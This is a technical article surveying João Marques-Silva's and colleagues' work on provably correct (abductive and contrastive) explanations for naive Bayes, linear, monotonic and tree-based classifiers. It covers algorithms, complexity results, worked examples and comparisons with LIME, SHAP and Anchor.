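# João Marques-Silva on tractable explanations for linear, monotonic and tree-ensemble classifiers

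## What is a formal explanation of a prediction, and what makes one tractable?

A classifier is a function that takes a value for every feature of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject". A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of features that provably determines it. As long as those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same, whatever values the other features take. The proof guarantees that the explanation is true of the classifier, even if the
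prediction is wrong about the applicant. A computer can always find such a set quickly for some kinds of classifier, but for others no known method is fast in every case. João Marques-Silva and several groups of co-authors worked out, mostly between 2020 and 2022, which of these two categories a number of common classifiers belong to.

Marques-Silva came to the subject from SAT solving, the design of programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The speaker page for his 2026 talk *Trustable Explainable AI* lists a 2009 CAV Award for that work. He was at the French research organisation CNRS, in Toulouse, from 2020 to March 2024, according to ICREA's *Marques Silva, Joao*, and is now a research professor of ICREA, a Catalan research institution, at the University of Lleida. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues for guarantees because, in high-risk uses,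 an explanation nobody can verify creates distrust.

That criticism is aimed at three popular programs that treat the classifier as a black box. LIME samples inputs close to the one being explained, records how the classifier labels them, and fits a simple model whose coefficients serve as importance scores. SHAP's scores come from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the expected output when that feature goes from free to fixed, over all the sets of other features that might already be fixed. Anchor returns a set of features, as a formal explanation does, but it only uses samples to estimate that the class is very likely to stay the same when those features are fixed.

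Sampling error is only part of the complaint, because exact SHAP scores can also mislead. Marques-Silva computed them for a small regression tree with three features, at an input where feature 1 alone determines the output and features 2 and 3 cannot change it. Feature 1 scored 0, while features 2 and 3 scored −0.0625 and −0.25. A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores correctly measure average influence over all inputs. But anyone who takes a zero to mean that a feature played no part would dismiss the only feature that determined this prediction.

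### "Why?" and "why not?"

A classifier κ assigns class c to an input v = (v₁, …, vₘ), where vᵢ is the value of feature i. The input and its class together form an instance.

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when they are fixed to the instance's values, and that loses the guarantee if any feature leaves the set. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called the same thing a PI-explanation, short for prime implicant, and some authors prefer "sufficient reason". A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of features that lets the prediction change once their values are free, and that again has no feature to spare. In symbols, X is an AXp if it is subset-minimal among the sets for which

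∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

and Y is a CXp if it is subset-minimal among the sets for which

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

Here x ranges over every combination of feature values, and "subset-minimal" means that no feature can go without breaking the condition.

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes/no features: steady income, guarantor and house. It approves an applicant who has an income and at least one of the other two, so it approves an applicant who has all three. For that applicant, income and guarantor together ensure approval, and neither does so alone, so {income, guarantor} is an AXp. {income, house} is an AXp for the same reason. Removing the income is enough to cause a rejection, so {income} is a CXp. The other CXp is {guarantor, house}, because an applicant who keeps the income is rejected only if both of the others are removed.

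Each AXp in this example is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, meaning that it shares a feature with every CXp but would not if any feature were removed. Likewise, the CXps {income} and {guarantor, house} are each minimal hitting sets of the AXps. Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that AXps and CXps are always related in this way, building on Raymond Reiter's theory of fault diagnosis from the 1980s.

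This holds because the two formulas are negations of each other, so freeing a set Y can change the class exactly when fixing all the other features is not sufficient. Suppose a set X misses some CXp. Then X lies within the features outside that CXp, and since fixing all of those is not sufficient, fixing X is not sufficient either. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, freeing every feature outside X can change the class, so those features contain a CXp, which X misses. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the minimal ones are the AXps. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal sets that hit every AXp.

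### The deletion loop

Finding an AXp takes surprisingly little machinery. Start with all features fixed, which trivially guarantees the prediction. Try to free each feature in turn, and run a sufficiency check: does fixing the remaining ones still guarantee the class? If so, drop the feature for good, and if not, put it back. For the loan applicant the loop runs like this:

| Feature tried | Still fixed | Sufficient? | Result |
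|---|---|---|---|
| income | guarantor, house | no, an applicant without income fails | keep income |
| guarantor | income, house | yes | drop guarantor |
| house | income | no, income alone fails | keep house |

The loop ends with {income, house}. Had it tried the house before the guarantor, it would have ended with {income, guarantor}.

One pass is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, since fixing more values only leaves fewer inputs to consider. So if the check fails without income while the guarantor and the house are both fixed, it will also fail without income later, when fewer features are fixed. The loop therefore never has to revisit a decision. For any classifier κ with m features, finding one AXp takes m sufficiency checks, so the time needed is m times that of a single check. A similar loop finds a CXp by starting with every feature free and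 fixing features for as long as the class can still change.

### Four tasks

The difficulty depends on whether the task is to check a given set, find one AXp, find a smallest AXp, or list all AXps.

A problem is in P, and is usually called tractable, if an algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that can be verified in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The sufficiency check is in coNP because a single counterexample (an input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features but lands in another class) is a certificate for "no". For classifiers in general the check is coNP-complete, as Cooper and Amgoud (2024) recall in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Verifying that a set is an AXp also requires showing that removing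 any one feature makes the set insufficient. This is an NP question, with one counterexample per feature as the certificate. The class D^P contains the problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question in this way, and its hardest problems are called D^P-complete.

Finding one AXp takes polynomial time whenever the sufficiency check does. The check takes polynomial time for naive Bayes, linear and monotonic classifiers, but is computationally hard for random forests and other tree ensembles.

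A smallest AXp, with the fewest features, can be much harder to find than a subset-minimal one, since the deletion loop doesn't control size. Shih and colleagues describe a university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and work experience and good grades are sufficient for that prediction. If the loop drops work experience first, it returns the other three features, a subset-minimal set that is one feature larger than the pair. By the duality, a smallest AXp is a smallest hitting set of the CXps. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, even when all the sets are written out, so a fast sufficiency check doesn't by itself make a smallest AXp easy to find.

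Listing every AXp is hard because a single prediction can have very many. In a naive Bayes classifier that Shih and colleagues trained to guess US Congress members' party from 16 votes, the prediction for one Republican had 30 AXps, the shortest with nine votes each. A simple majority rule over 21 yes/no features has 352,716 AXps for an input with 21 yeses, because any eleven of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. No algorithm can print an exponentially long list in polynomial time, so the fair standard is polynomial delay, which means a polynomial bound on the wait before each new answer. For most classifiers, the practical method is a modified version of MARCO, an algorithm from the study of contradictory formulas. It collects AXps and CXps together and uses each one it finds to rule out further candidates.

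When no fast check is available, a SAT solver can be used instead. One writes a formula of true/false variables that describes the classifier, fixes the chosen features and requires a different class. Any solution to the formula is a counterexample; if the solver proves there is none, the set of features is sufficient. A MaxSAT solver handles a related optimisation problem, which Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) define in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* as satisfying all the mandatory ("hard") clauses of a formula and as much total weight as possible of the optional ("soft") ones. This makes it useful for classifiers that add up weighted votes. Both solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but Marques-Silva points out that the same is true of the simplex method for linear programming, which industry has relied on for decades.

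### Compiling the whole classifier

The exact method available in 2018, by Shih and colleagues, first translated the entire classifier into an ordered decision diagram. This is a graph in which each node tests one feature, every path tests features in the same order, and each path ends in "yes" or "no". The translation branches on one feature at a time. Fixing some features leaves a smaller classifier over the others, and the algorithm merges two branches whenever their remaining classifiers agree on every input. A recursive procedure then computes all the AXps of an instance from the finished diagram. The diagram for the 16-vote Congress classifier had 630 nodes, and the explanations took about 0.02 seconds per instance on 2018 hardware.

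The diagram can grow very large as features are added. For a naive Bayes classifier with n features of at most b values each, it is guaranteed to have at most on the order of b^(n/2) nodes, and the bound on compilation time is n times that. With 40 yes/no features the bound is about a million nodes, and with 100 it is about 10¹⁵. Real diagrams are often much smaller, but Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. A diagram makes it easy to count the inputs that get a "yes", and for suitably chosen probabilities that count is enough to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two parts with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

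This proof shows that compiling is hard, but it doesn't settle whether explaining is, since a diagram can answer many questions about the classifier that don't need answering to explain a single prediction. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) addressed that open question in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) concludes that when only a few explanations are needed, it is better to compute them directly. Compilation is still an active line of work, and *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) presents a new compiler for Bayesian network classifiers with more than two classes.

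### Inputs that never occur

The definitions quantify over every combination of feature values, many of which never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, 2022) addresses this problem. AXps come out too long because they must also hold for impossible people, and CXps can be nonsensical. In one of the paper's examples, based on census records, changing a man's marital status to "married" flips the prediction while his household role remains "not in family".

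The fix is to write what is known about the inputs as a constraint φ and quantify only over inputs that satisfy it. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, did this for AXps of yes/no classifiers, and Yu and colleagues extended it to CXps and to any classifier that a logical solver can handle. Suppose the lender knows that every applicant with a house has a steady income. Then {house} is an AXp, and so is {income, guarantor}. {income, house} replaces the old CXp {income}, because no applicant can lose the income and keep the house. In general, every old AXp contains a new one, every new CXp contains an old one, and the hitting-set duality still holds.

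Yu and colleagues mined their constraints from the training data as if-then rules that had no exceptions in that data. The rules were more than 99% accurate on held-out data. On the census data, adding the rules reduced the average size of the smallest AXps for boosted trees from 5.0 features to 2.8, and increased that of the smallest CXps from 1.1 to 2.1. The rules also changed the share of the heuristic explainers' explanations that passed the formal test. The table gives the average share across 62 datasets, first without the rules and then with them.

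| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

So a large part of the heuristics' apparent failure came from counterexamples that could not exist. LIME and SHAP were also not designed to find sufficient sets. They score every feature, and Yu and colleagues turned the scores into sets by keeping the features whose scores had a sign favouring the prediction. But Anchor, which is designed to find sufficient sets, still failed more than a quarter of the time on the more lenient test.

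When the rules are mined from data, the guarantee holds only if the rules are true, and a rule with no exceptions in the data may have exceptions elsewhere. Yu and colleagues therefore run a deletion loop over the rules as well, and report a minimal set that the explanation depends on so that a person can inspect it.

Constraints can make some explanations superfluous. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate this with a classifier that predicts yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, a pregnant woman's prediction has two AXps, {woman} and {pregnant}, but the second is superfluous because the first already covers every pregnant person. In bad cases there are exponentially many such explanations. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping an explanation only if no other explanation covers strictly more of the possible inputs. Checking whether a sufficient set meets this condition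 is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above coNP, where even a SAT solver that answered instantly is not believed to be enough for a polynomial algorithm. They also consider testing explanations only against the rows of a dataset. This is fast for any classifier, since a check takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, but the guarantee then covers only those rows.

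Even the simpler repair can make the sufficiency check slow for a fast classifier. If φ can be any formula, the check is as hard as SAT for a classifier that reads a single feature, because the solver must determine whether φ permits an input in which that feature has the other value.

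## How can a naive Bayes or linear classifier be explained in log-linear time?

When no constraints link the features, checking sufficiency for a naive Bayes or linear classifier only requires adding up a few numbers. In a 2020 paper, Marques-Silva, Thomas Gerspacher, Martin Cooper, Alexey Ignatiev and Nina Narodytska used this fact to find a smallest AXp in log-linear time. For n features, that means time proportional to n log n, about what a computer needs to sort n numbers.

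### From probabilities to a sum

A naive Bayes classifier learns from data how common each class is and how common each feature value is within each class. To classify an input, it multiplies, for each class, the frequency of the class by the frequencies of the input's feature values within that class, then picks the class with the largest product. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each class.

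Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If there are only two classes, + and −, all that matters is which sum is larger, so one can subtract one from the other. The classifier then predicts + exactly when

ν(x) = w₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ) > 0

where w₀ = log Pr(+) − log Pr(−) and sᵢ(xᵢ) = log Pr(xᵢ | +) − log Pr(xᵢ | −). Each feature adds one term, which is positive if its value is more common in class + than in class −. (Zero has no logarithm, so a very large negative number stands in for it.) An ordinary linear classifier already has this form, with sᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ, so the same method explains both.

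The paper's example classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations they like. Ten percent of listeners are young, so the starting score w₀ is −2.19.

| Station | Young who like it | Old who like it | Score if liked | Score if not liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3% | 3.46 | −2.97 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | −2.95 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 2% | 34% | −2.83 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | −1.32 | 1.17 |

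One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4. The total is −2.19 + 3.46 + 2.95 − 2.83 + 1.17 = 2.56, so the classifier predicts "young".

### How far the score can fall

Call the instance's score its margin, Γ. Let δᵢ be the most that the score can fall when feature i goes free, which is the feature's current term minus its lowest possible term. The features contribute separately, so their worst cases simply add up. With every feature free, the score can fall to Γ − Σδᵢ. Write Φ for the negative of this number, so that Φ = Σδᵢ − Γ. Fixing a set X of features wins back their δ values, and X is therefore sufficient exactly when

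Σ δᵢ (over i in X) > Φ.

If Φ is negative, even the empty set is sufficient, because no input can change the class. For a prediction of −, the signs are reversed.

For the radio listener, the δ values are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. Station 3 has a δ of zero because liking it already counts against being young, so a change could only help the prediction. The four values add up to 14.82, and subtracting the margin of 2.56 gives Φ = 12.26. Stations 1 and 2 together reach 12.33, just above Φ. No set that leaves out either of them exceeds 8.92, so {1, 2} is the only AXp.

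The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives this listener a 93% probability of being young. It gives only 51% to another listener who likes station 1 and not station 2 but also likes both of the others.

### Why sorting is enough

Finding a smallest AXp means choosing as few features as possible whose δ values add up to more than Φ. The algorithm sorts the features by δ and takes them from the largest down until the sum passes Φ. This works because every feature adds one to the size of the AXp, so a larger δ is never a worse choice. The task resembles a version of the knapsack problem that asks for the lowest-priced set of items that reaches a required total weight. Knapsack is NP-hard because items differ in both price and weight, so one expensive heavy item may or may not be better than several cheap light ones.

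An exchange argument proves that the algorithm returns a smallest AXp. Suppose a smallest sufficient set has k features, and it contains a feature j but omits a feature i whose δ is at least as large. Replacing j with i keeps the size the same and cannot lower the sum of the δ values. Repeated swaps lead to the k features with the largest δ values, which must therefore also be sufficient. The algorithm stops after exactly k features, because these are sufficient and no smaller set is.

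The method's simplicity divided the paper's NeurIPS reviewers. One had expected the problem to be NP-hard, because compiling such a classifier is, but called it "obviously easy" after reading the paper. Another doubted that anyone needed the result, because linear classifiers are already far from opaque and most practitioners would think of keeping the features with the most impact.

The radio example partly answers that objection. Liking or not liking station 3 changes the score by 3.23, compared with 2.49 for station 4. A ranking by weight therefore puts station 3 higher, but fixing station 3 does not help guarantee this listener's prediction. Such a ranking also doesn't show how many features are needed, whereas Φ determines the exact number.

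Real-valued features need a lower and an upper bound. If a feature has weight 2, value 7 and a range from 0 to 10, its worst case is 0 and its δ is 14. With weight −2, the worst case is 10 and δ is 6. The explanation can then use a one-sided condition. With weight 2, for example, it can use "at least 7" instead of "exactly 7", because higher values only help the prediction. Widening a feature's range in the harmful direction raises Φ and the feature's δ by the same amount, so with a wide enough range every AXp must include that feature.

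### Listing all the explanations

The listing algorithm goes through the features in the same sorted order, trying first to include each one. When the sum passes Φ, it reports the set, backs up and tries leaving out the last feature it included. It abandons a branch as soon as including every undecided feature would not bring the sum past Φ.

Suppose the δ values are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and Φ is 6. The search then runs as follows:

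| Included | Left out | Sum so far | Highest sum still possible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | – | 9 | – | report {1, 2} |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 8 | – | report {1, 3} |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 7 | – | report {1, 4} |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 5 | abandon |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 7 | – | report {2, 3} |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 4 | 6 | abandon |
| – | 1, 2 | 0 | 5 | abandon |

Sorting the features ensures that every set the search reports is subset-minimal. The last feature added has the smallest δ in the set, and the sum did not exceed Φ without it. Removing any other feature would lower the sum by at least as much. The search also finds every AXp, because the sum stays at or below Φ until the AXp's last feature is added. Between two reports, the search backs up at most n steps and moves forward at most n, so the delay is polynomial. The first set reported is a smallest one, but later sets may not be in order of size.

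### The experiments

Marques-Silva and colleagues implemented both algorithms in a program called XPXLC and trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets. For each of 94,174 instances, XPXLC listed every AXp, up to a limit of a million. It took 0.23 seconds on average, and never more than 12, on a server with a 2006 processor. XPXLC found an average of about 29,200 AXps per instance, though the true average may be higher because of the limit.

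They compared it with STEP, the compilation tool of Shih, Choi and Darwiche. STEP compiled only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 GB of memory, running out of memory on 19 and out of time on 9. The successful compilations took between 1 and 4,300 seconds, and even without counting that time, STEP was 4 to 20 times slower at listing the AXps. Because STEP accepts only yes/no features, they had to split each feature into several and retrain the classifiers. They admit this fits badly with the independence assumption of naive Bayes. Unlike the sorting method, STEP also works on more general Bayesian networks.

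XPXLC took at most a few tens of microseconds per explanation, while Anchor averaged 1.55 seconds and SHAP 99.58 seconds. The difference is little evidence about the quality of Anchor and SHAP, because they treat the classifier as a black box, while XPXLC uses the classifier's weights directly.

The team also used the full lists to assess the heuristic explanations from Anchor and SHAP on two datasets, Adult (census records) and Spambase (emails). They counted how often each feature occurred in an instance's AXps, then measured what share of the features chosen by Anchor or SHAP were among the most common. Both usually did well, but in more than 2,000 instances Anchor's explanation included none of the most common features. The team calls this measure heuristic, and a low score is weak evidence of a mistake. In the example with δ values 5, 4, 3 and 2, {1, 4} is a correct explanation but would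 score only 50%, because feature 4 occurs in just one of the four AXps. A better check on Anchor is to test directly whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, as Yu and colleagues later did.

### What to do with thousands of explanations

A third NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that nobody can read 29,000 explanations of one prediction. One could show a user a few that differ as much as possible, but Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, proved that finding even two AXps that differ in at least a given number of features is NP-hard for a linear classifier with yes/no features. In the proof, they chose the weights so that any two such AXps would split a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. They add that this splitting problem is one of the easiest NP-hard problems in practice, so a program might still find varied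 explanations quickly.

Even a single AXp can be long. In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2022) found average lengths of 6.8 features out of 13 on the Adult data and 10.3 out of 23 on a mushroom dataset. They shortened the explanations by requiring the class to stay the same for at least a chosen share, rather than all, of the combinations of values that the free features can take.

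Their algorithm rounds the weights to whole numbers and fills in a table that counts how many combinations of the other features' values keep the class. Starting from an ordinary AXp, it then goes through the features and removes each one if the share of combinations that keep the class stays at or above the required level. In a five-station version of the radio example, {1, 2, 5} is an AXp. Dropping station 2 leaves {1, 5}, which keeps the class in 7 of the 8 combinations of the other three stations. With a required share of 95% and a target of at most four features, the average explanation length fell from 6.8 to 3.9 on Adult and from 10.3 to 4.8 on the mushroom data. The average share of combinations that kept the class was about 97% on Adult and 96% on the mushroom data.

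One pass of the loop no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result, because removing a feature can raise the share as well as lower it. All combinations also count equally toward the share, including those that never occur, so 97% of combinations may not correspond to 97% of actual people.

According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), an explanation that holds with probability 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest guaranteed one, even for a linear model. Suppose one yes/no feature is worth 1,000 points, 999 others are worth one point each, and an input needs 1,250 points to be classified as positive. If every answer is "yes", a guaranteed explanation needs the big feature and 250 small ones. The big feature alone is almost certain to be enough if the other answers are random, since about half of them will be "yes". The 250 small features belong in the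 explanation only if the user needs a guarantee rather than a good summary.

### More than two outcomes

The 2020 method handles two classes. With more classes, the predicted class must score higher than each of the others, so each comparison has its own sum and its own Φ. Finding one AXp is still fast. Cooper and Marques-Silva proved this for two-class classifiers that predict + only when several linear inequalities all hold, and the comparisons between multiple classes have the same form. A counterexample needs to break only one inequality, so the sufficiency check can test them one at a time.

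Finding a smallest AXp, however, is already NP-hard with three classes. A feature may count a lot against one rival class and little against another, so there is no single order to sort by. The hardness follows from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two halves with equal counts and equal sums. Each number s becomes a feature that counts s against one rival and C − s against the other, where C is larger than every number in the list. If each rival's Φ is just under half of the total counted against it, half of the features can exceed both Φ values only if their numbers add up to exactly half the list's sum.

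A similar difficulty arises with linear models that reject an input when its score falls between two thresholds, which Fernandes and Rocha (2026) studied in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*. For inputs that get a class, the sorting method still works, with the nearer threshold in place of zero. But the features fixed to explain a rejection must keep the score between the two thresholds, so Fernandes and Rocha used an integer programming solver for that case, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

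On a laptop, the program took an average of 23 milliseconds to explain a classified image of a handwritten 3 or 8 with 784 pixels, and 167 milliseconds to explain a rejected one, though only three images were rejected. Anchor took four to five minutes, and an earlier exact method that does not guarantee a smallest explanation took over a minute. On each of the nine other datasets, which had at most 60 features, the program averaged under 6 milliseconds.

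Explaining several linear models combined by vote is harder still. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that it is intractable even for a constant number of models. With three models and a majority vote, a counterexample has to make two of them predict a different class at once. The feature values that push one model furthest toward that class may push the other furthest away from it, so adding up separate worst cases no longer gives the right answer.

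## How can a monotonic classifier be explained without looking inside it?

The sorting method needs the classifier's weights, which a user may not have. If the classifier is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, the user can find an AXp by running it on a few well-chosen inputs. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues proved this in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021).

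A classifier κ is monotonic if, whenever every feature of a is at most the corresponding feature of b, κ(a) is at most κ(b). This definition assumes that the classes are ordered, such as grades from F to A, and that every feature has a lowest and highest value. People want monotonicity where a better record should never lead to a worse result. Cooper and Marques-Silva connect it with meritocratic fairness, the principle that a selection process should not favour a less qualified candidate. Researchers have built monotonic neural networks, random forests, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

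A linear classifier with two classes is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. If a feature has a negative weight, one can reverse its scale, for example by replacing a person's debt with the amount by which it falls below the maximum. So anyone who knows the signs of the weights can make any such classifier monotonic.

### Two runs instead of every input

Two inputs are enough to test whether a set of features is sufficient. Both keep those features at the instance's values, but one sets every free feature to its lowest value and the other sets them all to their highest. Any input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features lies between these two, and because the classifier is monotonic, its class lies between theirs. If both inputs get the same class, so does everything between them, and the set is sufficient. If they get different classes, at least one input gets a different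 class from the instance and is a counterexample.

The check is therefore exact and takes two runs of the classifier, whereas trying every combination of 20 free yes/no features would take more than a million. The deletion loop makes one check per feature, so it finds an AXp of a classifier with N features in about 2N runs. A reversed version of the loop finds a CXp in the same number of runs.

The paper's example is a classifier that grades students on four marks from 0 to 10. The score is either a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) or the mark for an optional research project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A. The inputs below list the marks in that order.

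| Mark freed | Lowest input | Grade | Highest input | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | 0, 10, 5, 0 | C | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | keep quiz |
| exam | 10, 0, 5, 0 | E | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | keep exam |
| homework | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | A | drop homework |
| project | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A | drop project |

The AXp is {quiz, exam}. To find a CXp, the loop starts with all four marks free and fixes them one by one. With the quiz fixed at 10, grades from E to A are still possible. Fixing the exam as well would leave only an A, so the loop leaves the exam free. It then fixes the homework and project marks, and the grade can still change, so {exam} is a CXp. Starting with the exam instead gives the other CXp, {quiz}.

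Adding up separate worst cases, as for a linear classifier, would not work here because of the project rule. Suppose the student also had a 9 for a project. Losing either the quiz mark or the project mark alone would leave the grade at an A, but losing both would lower it to a C. The two-point check handles this without requiring us to know the rule.

### How few runs are enough

For yes/no features, the loop is older than the literature on explanations. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) trace it to a 1988 algorithm by Dana Angluin, which runs the classifier once per feature. The 2021 paper extended it to numerical features, several classes and contrastive explanations.

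Blanc and colleagues designed a method to reduce the number of runs when a classifier has very many features but short explanations. Suppose every input has an explanation with at most k features. Their method starts with no features, adds the most influential ones, and uses Angluin's loop only to trim the result. It takes on the order of k⁸ log n runs for n features. Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, reduced this to k log n, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. For a million features and k = 5, k log n is about 100, although the actual number of runs could be several times larger because of the constant.

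All these methods, including the plain deletion loop, return at most k features. To see why, take an AXp for a "yes" and the input with a 1 for each feature in the AXp and a 0 everywhere else. Changing any of those 1s to a 0 turns the answer into a "no", so every explanation of that input must contain all the AXp's features. Since the input has an explanation with at most k features, the AXp also has at most k.

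But the instance may have an explanation with far fewer than k features. Gupta and Manoj proved that finding a smallest explanation can take on the order of as many runs as there are ways to choose k of the n features, which is about 75 million ways when n = 100 and k = 5.

### Why listing is harder

An algorithm can list all the explanations of a linear classifier with polynomial delay, but no algorithm can do this for monotonic classifiers unless P = NP. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prediction has more than N/2 AXps is NP-complete, as is the same question for CXps. A polynomial-delay algorithm could answer either question in polynomial time by listing explanations until it had found more than N/2 or there were none left.

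The proof turns any SAT formula into a monotonic classifier. For each variable p in the formula, the classifier has one yes/no feature for "p is true" and another for "p is false". It predicts "yes" if both features of some pair are on, or if the features that are on satisfy every clause. Turning on another feature never changes a "yes" to a "no", so the classifier is monotonic.

When the input to be explained has every feature on, each of the N/2 pairs is an AXp by itself. This assumes that no single feature satisfies the whole formula, but formulas where one does are easy to solve. Any other AXp cannot contain a full pair, so it must satisfy every clause without making a variable both true and false. Such a set exists exactly when the formula has a solution. For the formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)", the two pairs are AXps, and so are the formula's two solutions, {p true, q false}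 and {p false, q true}.

Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore used a SAT solver to guide the listing. Its formula has one variable per feature, which is true if the feature is free and false if it is fixed. Each solution gives a new combination of fixed and free features to try. If the two-point check finds that the fixed features are sufficient, the deletion loop reduces them to an AXp, and the algorithm adds a clause requiring at least one feature of that AXp to be free. Otherwise the free features contain a CXp, and the new clause requires at least one of its features to be fixed. The list is complete when the formula has no solutions left.

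For the student with an A, the solver might first free only homework, which leads to the AXp {quiz, exam}. It might then free the quiz and the project, which leads to the CXp {quiz}, and then the exam and homework, which leads to the CXp {exam}. The three resulting clauses require the quiz or the exam to be free, the quiz to be fixed and the exam to be fixed. They can't all be satisfied, so the search ends at the fourth call. In general, the algorithm makes one solver call per explanation and one more to finish.

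Every solver call solves an NP-complete problem, and the team acknowledges that this could be criticized. They reply that with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of explanations, the formulas are still far smaller than those modern solvers handle.

### The experiments

The team wrote a program called MonoXP and tested it on a MacBook Pro. Few monotonic classifiers were publicly available, so the tests were small. They compared MonoXP with Anchor on a monotonic decision tree that predicts bankruptcy risk and a monotonic tree ensemble trained on part of the Pima diabetes data.

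| | Bankruptcy risk | Pima diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 39 | 69 |
| Classifier calls per explanation, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Classifier calls per explanation, MonoXP | 24 | 16 |
| Time per explanation, Anchor | 0.11 s | 11.2 s |
| Time per explanation, MonoXP | 0.009 s | 1.8 s |
| Average number of features, Anchor | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| Average number of features, MonoXP | 2.0 | 1.27 |

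Anchor's rule had at least one counterexample in feature space for 25 of the 39 bankruptcy instances (64.1%) and 13 of the 69 diabetes instances (18.8%). Even rare counterexamples counted, though Anchor only aims for rules that usually hold. Some of the counterexamples may be impossible inputs, which accounted for many of the heuristics' failures in later tests by Yu and colleagues. Still, MonoXP's guaranteed explanations were about as short as Anchor's and needed far fewer runs.

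When the classifier was slow, running it took almost all the time. For a neural network that a tool called COMET had made monotonic, listing every explanation of a prediction about a car's fuel consumption took 105.92 seconds on average, and all but 0.02 seconds of that was spent running the classifier. For the diabetes ensemble, the classifier's share of the time was 99.54%. The SAT solver added almost no time, but these instances had only about two and nine explanations on average, respectively, so little can be inferred about how long the listing would take with thousands.

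### Is monotonicity necessary?

Marques-Silva and colleagues conjectured that full monotonicity is necessary for tractable explanations, but taken literally, the conjecture has a counterexample in decision trees. Suppose a tree raises an alarm if a patient's temperature is below 36 or above 38 degrees. For a patient at 39 degrees, the two-point check would get an alarm at both the lowest and the highest temperature and wrongly drop temperature from the explanation. Someone who can see the tree, however, can find a path to "no alarm" once the temperature is allowed to vary.

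Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used this idea in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*. Fixing a feature blocks every path that requires a different value for it. A set of features is sufficient exactly when fixing them blocks all paths to other classes, and checking this takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The method also works for decision graphs, in which branches can merge.

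For trees, even listing all the CXps takes polynomial time. Each path to another class gives one candidate, the set of features whose current values block that path. The CXps are the candidates that contain no smaller candidate. Finding a smallest AXp of a tree is still NP-hard. Trees need explaining despite their reputation for being easy to read, because the path an input follows can test many features that the prediction doesn't depend on.

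Cooper and Marques-Silva studied families of two-class classifiers in which setting some features of a classifier to constants gives another classifier in the family. They showed that, for any such family, finding one AXp for a "yes" takes polynomial time if and only if testing whether a classifier always predicts "yes" does. The deletion loop proves one direction, since it turns a polynomial-time test into a polynomial-time explainer. Conversely, an explainer can serve as the test, because its explanation for any input that gets a "yes" is empty exactly when the classifier always predicts "yes".

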